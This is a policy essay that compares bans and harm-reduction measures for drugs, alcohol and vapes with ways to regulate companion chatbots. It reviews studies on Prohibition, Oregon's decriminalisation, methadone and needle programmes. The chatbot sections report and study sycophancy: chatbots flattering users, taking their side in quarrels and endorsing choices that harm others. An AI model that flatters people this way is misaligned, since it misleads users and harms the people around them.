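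Drivers did not measurably change their behaviour in response to safety features they could not see, and the same may be true of chatbot users. If a company quietly trains its chatbot to ask for the other person's side of a quarrel, users have little reason to talk to it more. Advertising a "safe" companion, however, might attract people who had stayed away. Whether safer use leads to more use is an empirical question, in drug policy as well as for chatbots.

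Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, work out mathematically when a safer substitute for an addictive product backfires. In their model, people weigh the pleasure of each product against its price and its future harm. Using either one adds to the same addiction, which makes both more tempting. For people who already use the original product and take up the substitute, the long-run result is:

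Change in harm = positive constant × (addictiveness of the substitute − threshold) × use of the substitute

In the model, a substitute reduces harm if its addictiveness is below a threshold and increases harm if it is above. The threshold is higher when the substitute is better at replacing the original. If the substitute is extremely addictive, people end up using more of both. Anyone who used neither product before and takes up the substitute is worse off, because the substitute does some harm and replaces no older habit.

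Suppose one firm offers a less flattering companion while its rivals change nothing. If the new companion satisfies the same wish for companionship, users will tend to switch to it and harm will fall. If it mostly gets new people into the habit of confiding in chatbots, some may move on to the flattering ones. A rule that covers every firm reduces this risk, since there are fewer flattering chatbots to move on to. Cawley and Dragone also warn against judging too early, because in some of their simulations people use more of the original product at first and later give it up.

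### What would users do otherwise?

The ban's effect depends on what people do instead of talking to the chatbot. They might ring a friend, brood alone or watch videos. The worked example leaves this out and counts zero harm for the 60% of conversations that the ban ends.

In the example, suppose people vent to friends instead, and the friends' one-sided sympathy does half as much harm as the chatbot did. The ban then leaves 30,000 units of harm rather than 24,000. Suppose also that every 1,000 chatbot conversations people give up lead to one repaired friendship. The ban's total falls to 12,000, while the reform's rises to 13,000 because its 2 million extra conversations take time away from those repairs. This makes the ban slightly better.

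Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that, in the experiments on flattery, Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots mostly with strangers on the internet and advice columnists, whereas someone in a quarrel usually talks to a partner or a friend. A partner or friend may take their side even more readily than a chatbot.

A ban's effect on loneliness also depends on what people would do instead. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, while watching YouTube and sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. So a ban would presumably hurt someone who would otherwise watch YouTube. It might help someone who would otherwise have dinner with friends, but the experiment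 did not test that.

Bans and product rules need different comparisons. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call a companion harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. To judge a ban, one should compare users with people who have no chatbot, and to judge a rule against flattery, with users of a less flattering chatbot.

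Most experiments on flattery compare two chatbots, so they are fairly good evidence for changing chatbots but poor evidence for banning them. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared chatbot users with people who decided alone. They found that the chatbot narrowed disagreement, which counts against a ban.

The same reasoning applies to drugs. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, criticise attempts to decide which drugs to ban by ranking them from most to least harmful. Banning alcohol wouldn't necessarily reduce the damage it does, even though it may do more damage than most illegal drugs. "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies," they write. Comparing policies for chatbots also requires estimating how much each policy would change the harm.

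### Which harms should count?

A common unit of harm would make policies easier to compare, but none exists. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that no unit could measure both burglaries and battered children, and it is just as hard to say how many unrepaired quarrels are as bad as one psychotic episode. Caulkins and colleagues would rather show policymakers a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each kind of harm, and let them weigh the harms openly. For chatbots, such a table might show that a ban prevents a few delusions but takes away many people's comfort, a trade-off that a single total would hide.

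King (2020) goes further in *Harm Reduction*, arguing that harm reduction programmes do not really rest on calculations of total harm. A supervised injection site prevents deaths from overdose, but its supporters seldom count the harm of continued addiction or the annoyance to neighbours. According to King, they are motivated by compassion for people who are badly off, and they appeal to total harm afterwards.

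The formula is still useful despite King's objection, because a compassionate policy can backfire. But the objection does mean that two policies with the same total may not be equally good. Someone with no friends may benefit more from a companion chatbot than other people do and also be more at risk from it. Anyone who gives that person's interests extra weight will want to know how a policy affects lonely users in particular, which the average harm per conversation does not measure.

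### Differences between chatbots and drugs

A company can change its chatbot for all users overnight, without their cooperation, which is a strong point in favour of reform. By contrast, drug services such as needle exchanges have to attract their clients one by one. Seat belts also work only if drivers wear them, and the most reckless drivers may be the least willing.

A company that changes its chatbot can undo the change just as quickly, so a regulator would have to keep testing. A ban would also be easier to enforce on chatbots than on heroin, because a large company is easier to shut down than a network of dealers. That advantage shrinks if users can download a model and run it on their own computers.

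Flattery also cannot cause a fatal overdose. Supporters of drug harm reduction often argue that their first duty is to keep users alive, but this argument is much weaker when few users are in mortal danger. Switching to a substitute may be less dangerous too. Murkin points out that street heroin can contain fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, whereas someone who loses a favourite chatbot will probably find another that flatters about as much. Assuming a threefold increase in harm may therefore be too pessimistic for chatbots, which favours restriction. However, a mild harm is a weak reason for a ban. The harm can also be serious, since a suicidal user may move to an unregulated service that does less to direct people to help.

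Much of the damage from flattery may fall on other people. After the cancelled birthday dinner, for example, the sister doesn't get an apology. Drug use also harms others, and MacCoun and Martin report that a review of nearly 50 categories of drug-related harm found none that fell on the user alone. Harm to others is a reason to intervene even if the user is happy, and it favours a product rule because the harm comes from what the chatbot endorses.

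Although defenders of flattering chatbots can reasonably argue that friends also take sides and no law forbids it, a company that gives the same biased advice to millions of people is easier to regulate than their friends are. Regulating the company also intrudes less on private life.

Companion chatbots also give many users comfort and pleasure. Caulkins and colleagues observe that alcohol is legal partly because governments give weight to its pleasures, while they ignore those of illegal drugs. Ignoring the benefits of chatbots would distort the comparison just as much. In the version of the example where the replacement services are no more harmful than the original, the ban leaves 8,000 units of harm and the reform leaves 11,000. If every 1,000 conversations also bring half a unit of benefit, net harm falls to 4,000 under the ban and zero under the reform, so the reform becomes the better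 option.

However, people can like advice that makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel, so enjoyment is not always a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues found that some of the experiences Reddit users described resembled behavioural addiction, and they suggest stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic companions.

Children are the clearest case for restriction, because they cannot consent to a risk as adults can. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a user who compared AI with guns, alcohol and drugs and wanted age checks, parental controls and separate modes for minors and adults. But a separate mode changes the product and leaves children with access. Their inability to consent justifies protecting them, and whether a ban or a safer chatbot would protect them better depends on where they would go if they were banned.

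A ban is also less disruptive when few people use the product. Caulkins and colleagues argue that it is much easier to keep a rare drug illegal than to outlaw one that millions already take. General chatbots, like alcohol, are already widely used, so banning them would be disruptive. Talking toys are a better candidate for a ban. Knox and colleagues mention stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three, and a government could stop their sale without taking a familiar tool away from many people.

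### May governments protect adults from flattery?

The formula doesn't help people who think that adults have a right to take drugs, or that taking drugs is wrong whatever the consequences. MacCoun and Martin suggest a thought experiment to test for such views. A hypothetical drug called Rhapsodol gives half an hour of beautiful visions and love for all living creatures, works only if the user lies or sits still, and has no lasting effects. Someone who would still ban it probably objects to drug use for reasons beyond harm.

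A similar test works for flattery. Suppose a chatbot tells a man every evening that he is brilliant, but this doesn't change what he believes or how he treats people the next day. Some people would still find this undignified, but most would probably not want a law against it, which suggests that their case for regulating flattery depends on its effects.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the state may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. On this view, a government may act on behalf of the sister, but it may not save the girl from her own vanity once she is an adult. Caulkins and Reuter cite writers who also deny that the state may protect people from themselves, and others who reply that drug users may be worse than other consumers at protecting their own interests.

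A stronger reply is that many users, like Cheng and colleagues' participants, don't know they are being flattered. People can't freely choose flattery if they mistake it for an honest opinion. A rule against passing flattery off as honest advice is therefore more like a law against false labelling than a ban on alcohol, and even a follower of Mill might accept it.

This reply does not cover people who know that a chatbot is flattering them and want it to continue. Knox and colleagues distinguish what people want now from what they want to want. A smoker who is trying to quit may still ask for a cigarette, but giving her one serves only what she wants now. Some chatbot users may be in a similar position. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* quotes one who wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." But it would be presumptuous to assume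 that every contented user secretly wants to stop.

A compromise is to make honest advice the default and let adults turn flattery on. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* reports that users asked for something like this, with clearly marked modes in place of a flattering default. This compromise is less paternalistic than a ban, and it would keep people from mistaking flattery for honesty. But the people who turn flattery on may include those it harms most, such as a man in the early stages of mania who is tired of being doubted. A user who chooses flattery also cannot consent for the sister, so Mill's principle would still allow a government to limit what the flattering mode may endorse.

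## What happened when governments banned or restricted drugs, alcohol and vapes?

Bans on alcohol, drugs and vapes have usually reduced use, but some people who didn't quit switched to something more dangerous. Narrower restrictions, such as a minimum drinking age or a higher price for alcohol, have saved lives with much less switching. The effects of removing penalties for drug possession are less certain, and researchers still disagree about whether it raised overdose deaths in Oregon.

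### Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it at home. The ban destroyed the legal industry. According to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a history by Jack Blocker, the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later.

Nobody kept sales figures for alcohol during Prohibition, so researchers have to infer how much people drank. In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) put consumption per person in 1934, the first year after repeal, at 37% of its 1910 peak. It reached 58% by 1939 and did not pass that peak until the 1970s.

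The ban does not account for all of this. The Depression had left people with less to spend, and even cigarettes, which stayed legal, sold about 15% less per person in 1933 than in 1929. Some drinkers were presumably still buying from bootleggers in 1934, and the figures don't include those sales.

Cirrhosis deaths suggest a smaller effect. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills (2004) estimated that the national ban reduced these deaths by 10–20%, while earlier state bans had little effect. According to Blocker's history, cirrhosis deaths had already fallen steeply in the late 1910s, as Americans turned against drinking and more states banned alcohol. They rose again during the 1920s, but generally not to their old level.

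In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, the economist Miron (1999) found that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it, perhaps because the ban made alcohol more appealing or did not raise its price much. Jacks and colleagues cite estimates that prices rose at least fivefold, which would make an increase in drinking surprising. Most of the evidence, however, suggests that Americans drank substantially less at first and that drinking later rose part of the way back.

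People who kept drinking during Prohibition faced a new risk of poisoning. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, so in the mid-1920s the federal government required manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is almost impossible to remove. Jacks and colleagues compared cities that legalised alcohol at different times after 1933. They found that legalisation reduced deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisoning, by 11.6%, or about 3,277 urban deaths a year.

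But the same researchers had found earlier that infant mortality rose by 2.4 deaths per 1,000 births in counties that legalised alcohol, and by even more in dry counties with wet neighbours. They conclude that repeal probably harmed public health overall in the short run. If they are right, Prohibition saved more lives, mostly those of infants, than it took, even though it led to the poisoning of thousands of drinkers.

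The evidence on violence is just as mixed. Owens (2014), in *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*, found no clear effect on the total number of homicides. She attributes this to a rise in gang killings offset by a fall in drunken ones. She had no records of why people were killed in the 1920s, so she used victims' ages as a proxy. In modern data, victims of black-market violence are 60% more likely than other homicide victims to be in their twenties. When states went dry, the homicide rate for people in their twenties rose by as much as 18% relative to other age groups.

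The balance may also have changed over time. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) found that state bans reduced homicides in cities as soon as enforcement began, but had no measurable effect after three years. In Chicago, the homicide rate rose by 21% during Prohibition while alcohol-related killings did not change, according to *Homicide in Chicago from 1890 to 1930*. Milder rules can also create violent black markets. *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* finds that after South Carolina replaced private liquor sellers with a state monopoly in 1893, the resulting black market increased homicide.

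### Do bans make products stronger?

In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, proposed an "iron law of prohibition", under which drugs become more potent as the police crack down harder. Smugglers have a reason to prefer stronger products, because a lorry full of whisky at 40% alcohol carries eight times as much alcohol as the same lorry full of beer at 5%, and the driver runs the same risk of arrest.

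Alcohol Prohibition fits this fairly well. Beer drinking collapsed and spirits became a larger share of the alcohol people drank. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) cites data suggesting that the potency of alcohol rose by 150%. But according to Blocker's history, people still drank a smaller volume of spirits than before the ban, so the typical drink grew stronger mainly because they drank so much less beer.

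The argument that restriction leads to more compact drugs is weaker for opioids. In 2017 two public health researchers, Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis, argued that crackdowns had moved American users from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, which is far more compact. But fentanyl has other advantages for traffickers. Undark explains that a laboratory can make it cheaply anywhere, while heroin depends on a poppy harvest. Fentanyl also reaches the United States in pills that weigh about 120 milligrams and contain only two milligrams of the drug. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, points out that traffickers desperate to save space would press the pills after crossing the border.

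Legal products have grown stronger too. Keith Humphreys, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, cites wine and legal cannabis, and thinks sellers raise potency because it makes money. American cannabis also grew stronger while it was illegal. *The war on marijuana* reports a 53% rise in potency after 1992, as arrests increased. If strength rises both before and after legalisation, the ban is unlikely to be the main cause.

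Enforcement can even make drugs weaker. When supplies run short, dealers dilute them with other substances and tend to keep doing so after the shortage ends, according to *Organised crime and the efforts to combat it*. So the iron law is at best a tendency. Smugglers have a reason to prefer compact goods, but the final product's strength depends just as much on what buyers want and what is cheap to make.

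A better-supported danger is that buyers no longer know what they are getting. *Missed opportunities* describes research in which fatal overdoses within 100 metres of an opioid seizure more than doubled in the following week. Customers who lose a familiar dealer have to buy from a stranger and guess the dose. Jennifer Carroll, who worked on a study of this kind in Indianapolis, told Undark that people die because of this uncertainty rather than the drugs' potency itself.

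The smuggling argument does not apply to chatbots, because they don't have to be physically transported. The commercial argument does apply, since a company can profit from making a legal product more appealing. The problem of unfamiliar suppliers also applies, because a user who loses a well-known chatbot may not be able to tell whether an obscure replacement will respond sensibly in a crisis.

Bans on newly invented drugs have led to a different kind of substitution. Chemists design these drugs to imitate illegal ones without being covered by the law, so when a government bans one, another tends to replace it. In 2016 Britain tried to end this cycle by prohibiting the sale of almost any psychoactive substance it had not exempted. In *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026) checked which drugs laboratories had found in the bodies of people who died between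 2007 and 2022.

British drug bans often seemed to have little effect until China, where factories made many of the drugs, introduced its own. Laboratories found synthetic cannabinoids 112 times in 2021, five years after the British law. China banned most synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021, and laboratories found them 14 times in 2022. The study only compares dates, so the fall may have other causes, but such a steep fall so soon after the Chinese ban is hard to explain as chance.

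New stimulants also declined, and Rock and colleagues think people who had used them went back to cocaine. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022. But they had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, so the ban can explain only part of the increase.

### Removing penalties for drug possession

Under decriminalisation, someone caught with a small amount of heroin no longer faces prosecution, but selling the drug remains illegal, so users still have to buy it from dealers. Comparing places before and after decriminalisation therefore tests the effect of punishing users.

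Portugal decriminalised possession of up to about ten days' supply of any drug in 2001. The police still confiscate the drugs and send the person to a local panel, which can impose a fine or suggest treatment. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) summarises one study which found that the change led to fewer overdose deaths.

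Portugal was also expanding treatment at the time. Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens reported in the *British Journal of Criminology* in 2010 that the number of drug users in treatment grew from about 24,000 in 1998 to 39,000 in 2008. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new law and how much from the expanded treatment.

Oregon copied the decriminalization more successfully than the treatment. Its voters passed Measure 110 in November 2020, and from February 2021 people caught with a small amount of a hard drug got a $100 fine, which Scientific American compares to a parking ticket. The measure also directed cannabis tax revenue to treatment and other services. Overdose deaths then rose by 41% within a year, compared with 13% nationally. In 2024 the state made possession a crime again, punishable by up to six months in jail (Brown University, 2024).

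Fentanyl spread across the United States from east to west over several years and reached Oregon's drug market in large quantities in the first half of 2021, just as decriminalisation took effect there. An early study attributed 182 extra deaths in 2021 to decriminalisation. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to separate its effect from fentanyl's in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*.

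The researchers used trends in other states to estimate how many people would have died in Oregon without the measure. Before accounting for fentanyl, they found 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people every half-year than expected. When they adjusted for the share of drugs seized in each state that contained fentanyl, the estimate changed to 0.51 fewer deaths per 100,000 every half-year. Over the two years, the confidence interval ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more.

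*Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* (Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa, 2026) disputes this correction. Suppose a state's police send a laboratory 100 samples of fentanyl and 900 of other drugs, so fentanyl makes up 10%. If officers stop arresting people for possession and send the same 100 fentanyl samples but only 400 of other drugs, the share doubles to 20% without any more fentanyl on the street. A model using that share could then wrongly attribute deaths caused by the law to fentanyl. Using other measures of fentanyl, Hall and colleagues still find that overdoses rose, and they estimate 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023.

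Their objection is a good one, but their own results are puzzling too. They estimate 1,895 excess deaths over the same three years in Washington State, where a court struck down the possession law in February 2021 and legislators replaced it with a lesser offence that July. A five-month gap in the law could have had such a long effect only if something else, such as a low number of arrests, continued after the gap ended. A separate 2026 study, described in ACSH's *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"*, found that Oregon's overdose deaths began rising sharply in December 2019, 14 months before decriminalisation.

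Fentanyl probably caused most of the rise, and the measure may or may not have added to it. The events after the reversal do little to settle the question. A year later, Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that possession arrests had spiked and overdose deaths seemed to be falling. But deaths were falling nationwide, by 27% in 2024 according to CFJC Today's *B.C. to end drug decriminalization project, after 'challenging' three-year-experiment*.

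Oregon's Measure 110 failed to provide enough help. Zoorob and colleagues note that treatment capacity did not grow enough to meet the need. Right Now Oregon's *Audit says Measure 110 falls short on coordination and measurable outcomes* (2025) describes unstable management, poor links with the rest of the health system and data too patchy to show whether the measure's funding had reduced overdoses.

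Arrests had not reached many people either. In 2016, near the height of enforcement under the old law, Oregon police made about 23,000 possession arrests, equal to only 7% of the number of residents with a drug addiction, according to OPB's *A Portland State University study upends assumptions about Measure 110 impacts* (2024). Even if every arrest had led to treatment, most addicted people would have gone without it. Removing a penalty spares people a criminal record but does not make more treatment available.

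British Columbia ran a similar experiment from January 2023 to January 2026. An exemption let adults carry up to a combined 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA. *Stable patterns, shifting risks* notes that many regular users buy more than that at a time, so they could still be arrested. Newsday reports that complaints about public drug use led the province in 2024 to limit the exemption largely to homes, shelters and health services.

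The province had already been letting doctors prescribe opioids as a safer alternative to street drugs since 2020. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other provinces and found that opioid overdose hospitalisations were 33% higher under that policy than before it, and 58% higher once decriminalisation was added. The difference between the two periods was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out two provinces with small prescribing programmes of their own. They found no clear change in deaths, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

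When British Columbia's decriminalisation pilot ended, the health minister, Josie Osborne, told Radio NL that there had been no large increase in people seeking care or using services. Drug deaths in the province fell by 10% in 2024, compared with 15% in Ontario, according to CFJC Today. The pilot therefore didn't produce the hoped-for rush into treatment, and these figures don't show that it increased deaths. Because the policy mostly changed what the police did, its results don't show that harm reduction in general fails. Similarly, leaving companion chatbots legal would not by itself make them less harmful.

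### Flavoured vapes and prescription-only vapes

Vapes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. They are much less harmful than cigarettes and help some smokers to quit, but they also attract teenagers who have never smoked. Several American states have therefore banned the sale of vapes in any flavour except tobacco.

In a 2024 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Abigail Friedman, Michael Pesko and Travis Whitacre found that after the ban, daily vaping among people aged 18 to 29 fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, compared with trends in other states. That is roughly three new daily smokers for every five people who gave up daily vaping. On these figures, the ban does more harm than good if smoking is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as vaping, and the true ratio is almost certainly far higher. Friedman and other colleagues also analysed American retail sales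 and found that shops sold a dozen or more extra cigarettes for every small vape pod they no longer sold.

These estimates come from comparing states, so other differences between the states may explain some of the increase in smoking. A ban could also do more good for young teenagers, who have less reason to smoke. But the studies illustrate how restricting the safer of two products can backfire when the more dangerous one is sold in the same shops.

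Canada's ban on menthol cigarettes had a better result because it removed a flavour from the dangerous product. In a 2021 study in *Tobacco Control*, Janet Chung-Hall, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues followed smokers before and after the ban. About 59% of menthol smokers switched to ordinary cigarettes, 22% quit, and the rest still got menthols, mostly from First Nations reserves. Among smokers who had not used menthols, 15% quit over the same period, so the ban probably led about 7% of menthol smokers to quit.

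The menthol ban is the closest of these policies to a product rule against flattery, because it removed one appealing feature but left cigarettes on sale. Most menthol smokers switched to ordinary cigarettes, and a fifth sought out menthols. A rule against flattery would do more for the users who switch, because a less flattering chatbot gives better advice, while ordinary cigarettes are no healthier than menthols.

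Australia chose a stricter approach. From October 2021, adults needed a prescription to buy or import vapes containing nicotine. In the government's household survey of 2022–23, 7% of people aged 14 and over were using vapes, up from 2.5% in 2019, and most had no prescription. Shops could still sell vapes without nicotine, so importers left nicotine off the label, and inspectors had to test a vape to know whether it was illegal.

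The government closed this gap in 2024 by banning imports of disposable vapes and then limiting all sales to pharmacies. That October it let pharmacists sell weaker nicotine vapes to adults without a prescription. The first version of the model evidently failed to stop vaping from spreading. But shopkeepers could evade that version with a misleading label, so its failure is limited evidence about how a well-enforced prescription system would work.

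### Drinking ages and alcohol prices

The United States moved to a minimum drinking age of 21 during the 1980s, after Congress threatened to withhold road funding from states with a lower one. Many younger people drink anyway, but the law still has a measurable effect, because alcohol suddenly becomes easier to get on their twenty-first birthday, when little else in their lives changes.

In a 2009 study in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared Americans just under the legal drinking age of 21 with those just over it. People drank on 21% more days once they reached that age, and their death rate rose by 9%, mainly because of car crashes, alcohol-related deaths and suicides. A restriction can evidently save lives even when it is easy to evade.

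Part of the jump may come from inexperience with legal drinking, which a lower age limit would only shift to a younger age. An earlier review of American studies by Ruth Shults and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at changes in the law. It found that raising the drinking age typically reduced crashes among the affected age groups by 16%. But Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum argued in 2009 that the benefit came mainly from states that had chosen to raise the age before Congress pressured them. If so, the effect depends partly on whether local people support the law.

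Raising the price of alcohol affects everyone who buys it. Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues combined 112 studies in 2009 and found that a 10% price rise reduces consumption of beer by about 5%, wine by 7% and spirits by 8%. Heavy drinkers cut back by only about 3%, but because they drink so much, that can still be a lot of alcohol.

A minimum price affects heavy drinkers more directly, because they buy much of the cheapest alcohol. In May 2018 Scotland set a floor of 50 pence per unit, which is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. This sharply raised the price of strong cider but made little difference to the price of a good bottle of wine. Alcohol sales fell by about 3%. In a 2023 study in *The Lancet* that used England as a comparison, Grant Wyper and colleagues estimated that deaths caused entirely by alcohol fell by 13%. Hospital admissions fell by about 4%, though this could have been due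 to chance.

The policy harmed some people with alcohol dependence, who spent less on food so that they could keep drinking. There was little sign that many people switched to illegal drugs or home-made spirits, perhaps because legal alcohol was still easy to buy and not drastically more expensive.

A very high tax starts to work like a ban, since smokers can save a lot of money by buying from criminals. Australia taxes cigarettes so heavily that illegal tobacco has become a large business, and rival gangs have firebombed well over a hundred shops since 2023.

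### When restriction has worked

Restrictions have worked best when users could not easily switch to a more harmful product. Scottish drinkers who could no longer afford strong cider mostly bought less alcohol, while young Americans who could no longer buy flavoured vapes could still buy cigarettes in the same shop. This is an argument against chatbot rules that cover only dedicated companion apps, since most people who use AI for companionship already use general assistants for it.

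Controlling supply at its source has also helped. China could close factories that British police could not reach, and Scotland could inspect supermarkets. Bootleggers were harder to control because they needed only a still and some industrial alcohol. Successes against illegal producers also tend to fade. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists several shortages, including a heroin drought in Australia around 2000, but all were temporary. Chatbot companies resemble supermarkets more than bootleggers in this respect, as long as a few large companies supply most chatbots.

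A restriction is easier to sustain when it targets a narrow group. The drinking age leaves adults free to buy alcohol, so shops have a legal business that they could lose by selling to teenagers. National Prohibition gave sellers no such reason to cooperate. An age limit for companion chatbots could work similarly, although websites would need another way to check age because they can't look at a customer's face as a barman can.

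## What has harm reduction achieved for drug users and smokers?

Methadone and similar medicines have the strongest record of any harm reduction measure, because opioid users die far less often while they take them. Needle programmes have reduced HIV but may do less against hepatitis C, and e-cigarettes help more smokers to quit than nicotine patches or gum. Other measures have failed, and the worst of these was the "light" cigarette.

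### Clean needles, HIV and hepatitis C

Needle programmes shorten the time that contaminated syringes stay in circulation. Most studies of their effect compare infections among people who use a programme with those among people who rarely or never do. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024) summarises 33 reviews of such research. One review pooled 12 studies and found that programme users became infected with HIV at 66% of the rate of other injectors (relative risk 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.01). The interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. In the higher-quality studies, the relative risk was 0.42.

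*Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that the programmes reduce HIV, but at most four of the 133 studies behind the overview were randomised trials.

The evidence on hepatitis C is weaker. Platt, Minozzi and colleagues (2017), in *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission*, found five studies of people with "high coverage", which usually meant a sterile syringe for every injection or regular visits to a programme. The two European studies gave a relative risk of 0.24 (interval 0.09 to 0.62). The three North American studies gave 1.25 (interval 0.63 to 2.46), which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. A journal version of the review, *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing HCV transmission* (2017),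 gives less favourable figures of 0.44 for Europe and 1.58 for North America.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers measured coverage. According to LSHTM's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, European studies tended to measure whether people had a sterile syringe for every injection, while North American ones often counted visits. Someone can visit every week and still run out of syringes. The two European studies were also the only cross-sectional ones, which surveyed people at one point in time instead of following them, so the effect of region is hard to separate from the effect of method.

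Needle exchange programmes also attract people who inject often and are already at high risk. This could explain why Davis, Daily and colleagues (2017), in *Needle exchange programs for the prevention of hepatitis C virus infection*, found twice the rate of hepatitis C among programme users in one of their two analyses. They found no clear difference in the other.

Hepatitis C is also harder to stop than HIV. A syringe contaminated with it is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV, according to *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, a study of drug users in Haiphong, Vietnam. Hepatitis C can also spread through shared spoons, filters and water.

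Suppose someone borrows a contaminated syringe 20 times a year, and each use carries a 1% risk of HIV and a 10% risk of hepatitis C. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.99^20 = 18% for HIV and 1 − 0.9^20 = 88% for hepatitis C. A programme that halves the borrowing cuts the HIV risk almost in half, to 10%, but the hepatitis C risk only to 65%. These figures are invented, but they show why a partial measure can work well against one harm and poorly against another.

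To reduce hepatitis C infections, a programme has to supply clean needles for nearly every injection or reduce injecting itself. Platt and colleagues found no benefit from low needle coverage. Methadone or buprenorphine halved the risk of infection, and three studies of either drug combined with high needle coverage found a 74% reduction.

### Methadone and buprenorphine

Heroin wears off within hours, so a dependent user has to keep finding the next dose to avoid withdrawal. Opioid agonist treatment replaces heroin with a prescribed opioid that lasts much longer, usually methadone or buprenorphine. Patients know the dose, and they don't need a needle because they swallow methadone or let buprenorphine dissolve under the tongue. Some people object to the treatment because patients remain dependent on an opioid.

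*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 studies that followed patients in and out of treatment, including 122,885 people who took methadone. For every 1,000 people followed for a year, 11.3 died while on methadone and 36.1 while off it. The relative difference was larger for overdose deaths, at 2.6 on methadone and 12.7 off it. With buprenorphine, deaths from all causes were 4.3 in treatment and 9.5 out of it, but almost all of that evidence came from Australia.

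People who leave treatment differ from those who stay. Someone whose life is getting much worse may stop collecting prescriptions and then die of causes that methadone would not have prevented. When researchers adjusted for patients' circumstances at the start, the gap in deaths between the two groups stayed the same or widened, but few had measured how those circumstances changed later.

A small Swedish trial avoids this problem. Johan Kakko and colleagues, who published their results in *The Lancet* in 2003, randomly assigned 40 people dependent on heroin to a year of buprenorphine or to a six-day taper followed by a placebo. They offered both groups the same counselling. After a year, 75% of the buprenorphine group were still in treatment and none of the group had died. Nobody in the placebo group was still in treatment, and four of the 20 had died.

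Counselling alone seems to protect people much less than methadone or buprenorphine. *Impact of treatment for opioid dependence on fatal drug‐related poisoning* (Pierce, Bird and colleagues, 2015) followed 151,983 patients in England. Those who received only psychological support died of drug poisoning at twice the rate of those on either medicine, and about as often as people in no treatment. The patients who received only support may have differed in other ways from those on medicine, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the medicine.

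Opioid agonist treatment can also save lives across a whole region. Chaillon, Bharat and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the population‐level impact of opioid agonist treatment on mortality*, simulated what would have happened to 49,359 patients in New South Wales, Australia, without the treatment. They estimate that it prevented 53% of the group's overdose deaths and 27% of its other deaths between 2001 and 2020.

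### The danger after stopping

The first weeks after treatment are the most dangerous. Sordo and colleagues had separate figures for this period from a smaller set of studies:

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 person-years, methadone | Deaths per 1,000 person-years, buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|
| First four weeks of treatment | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Rest of treatment | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| First four weeks after stopping | 32.1 | 32.0 |
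| Later time out of treatment | 13.5 | 10.9 |

At these rates, about one person in 400 dies in the four weeks after stopping methadone, compared with one in 2,200 during four weeks of settled treatment.

Non-fatal overdoses follow a similar pattern. Domzaridou, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment*, studied 20,898 patients at English general practices. In the first four weeks off treatment, patients had a first overdose requiring hospital care at 2.88 times the rate during settled treatment. Including repeat overdoses raised the ratio to 13.39, probably because some patients overdosed several times in quick succession.

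The usual explanation is lost tolerance. People who regularly use opioids can survive a dose that would stop a new user's breathing, but their tolerance fades after they stop using. If they then go back to their old dose of heroin, they may die.

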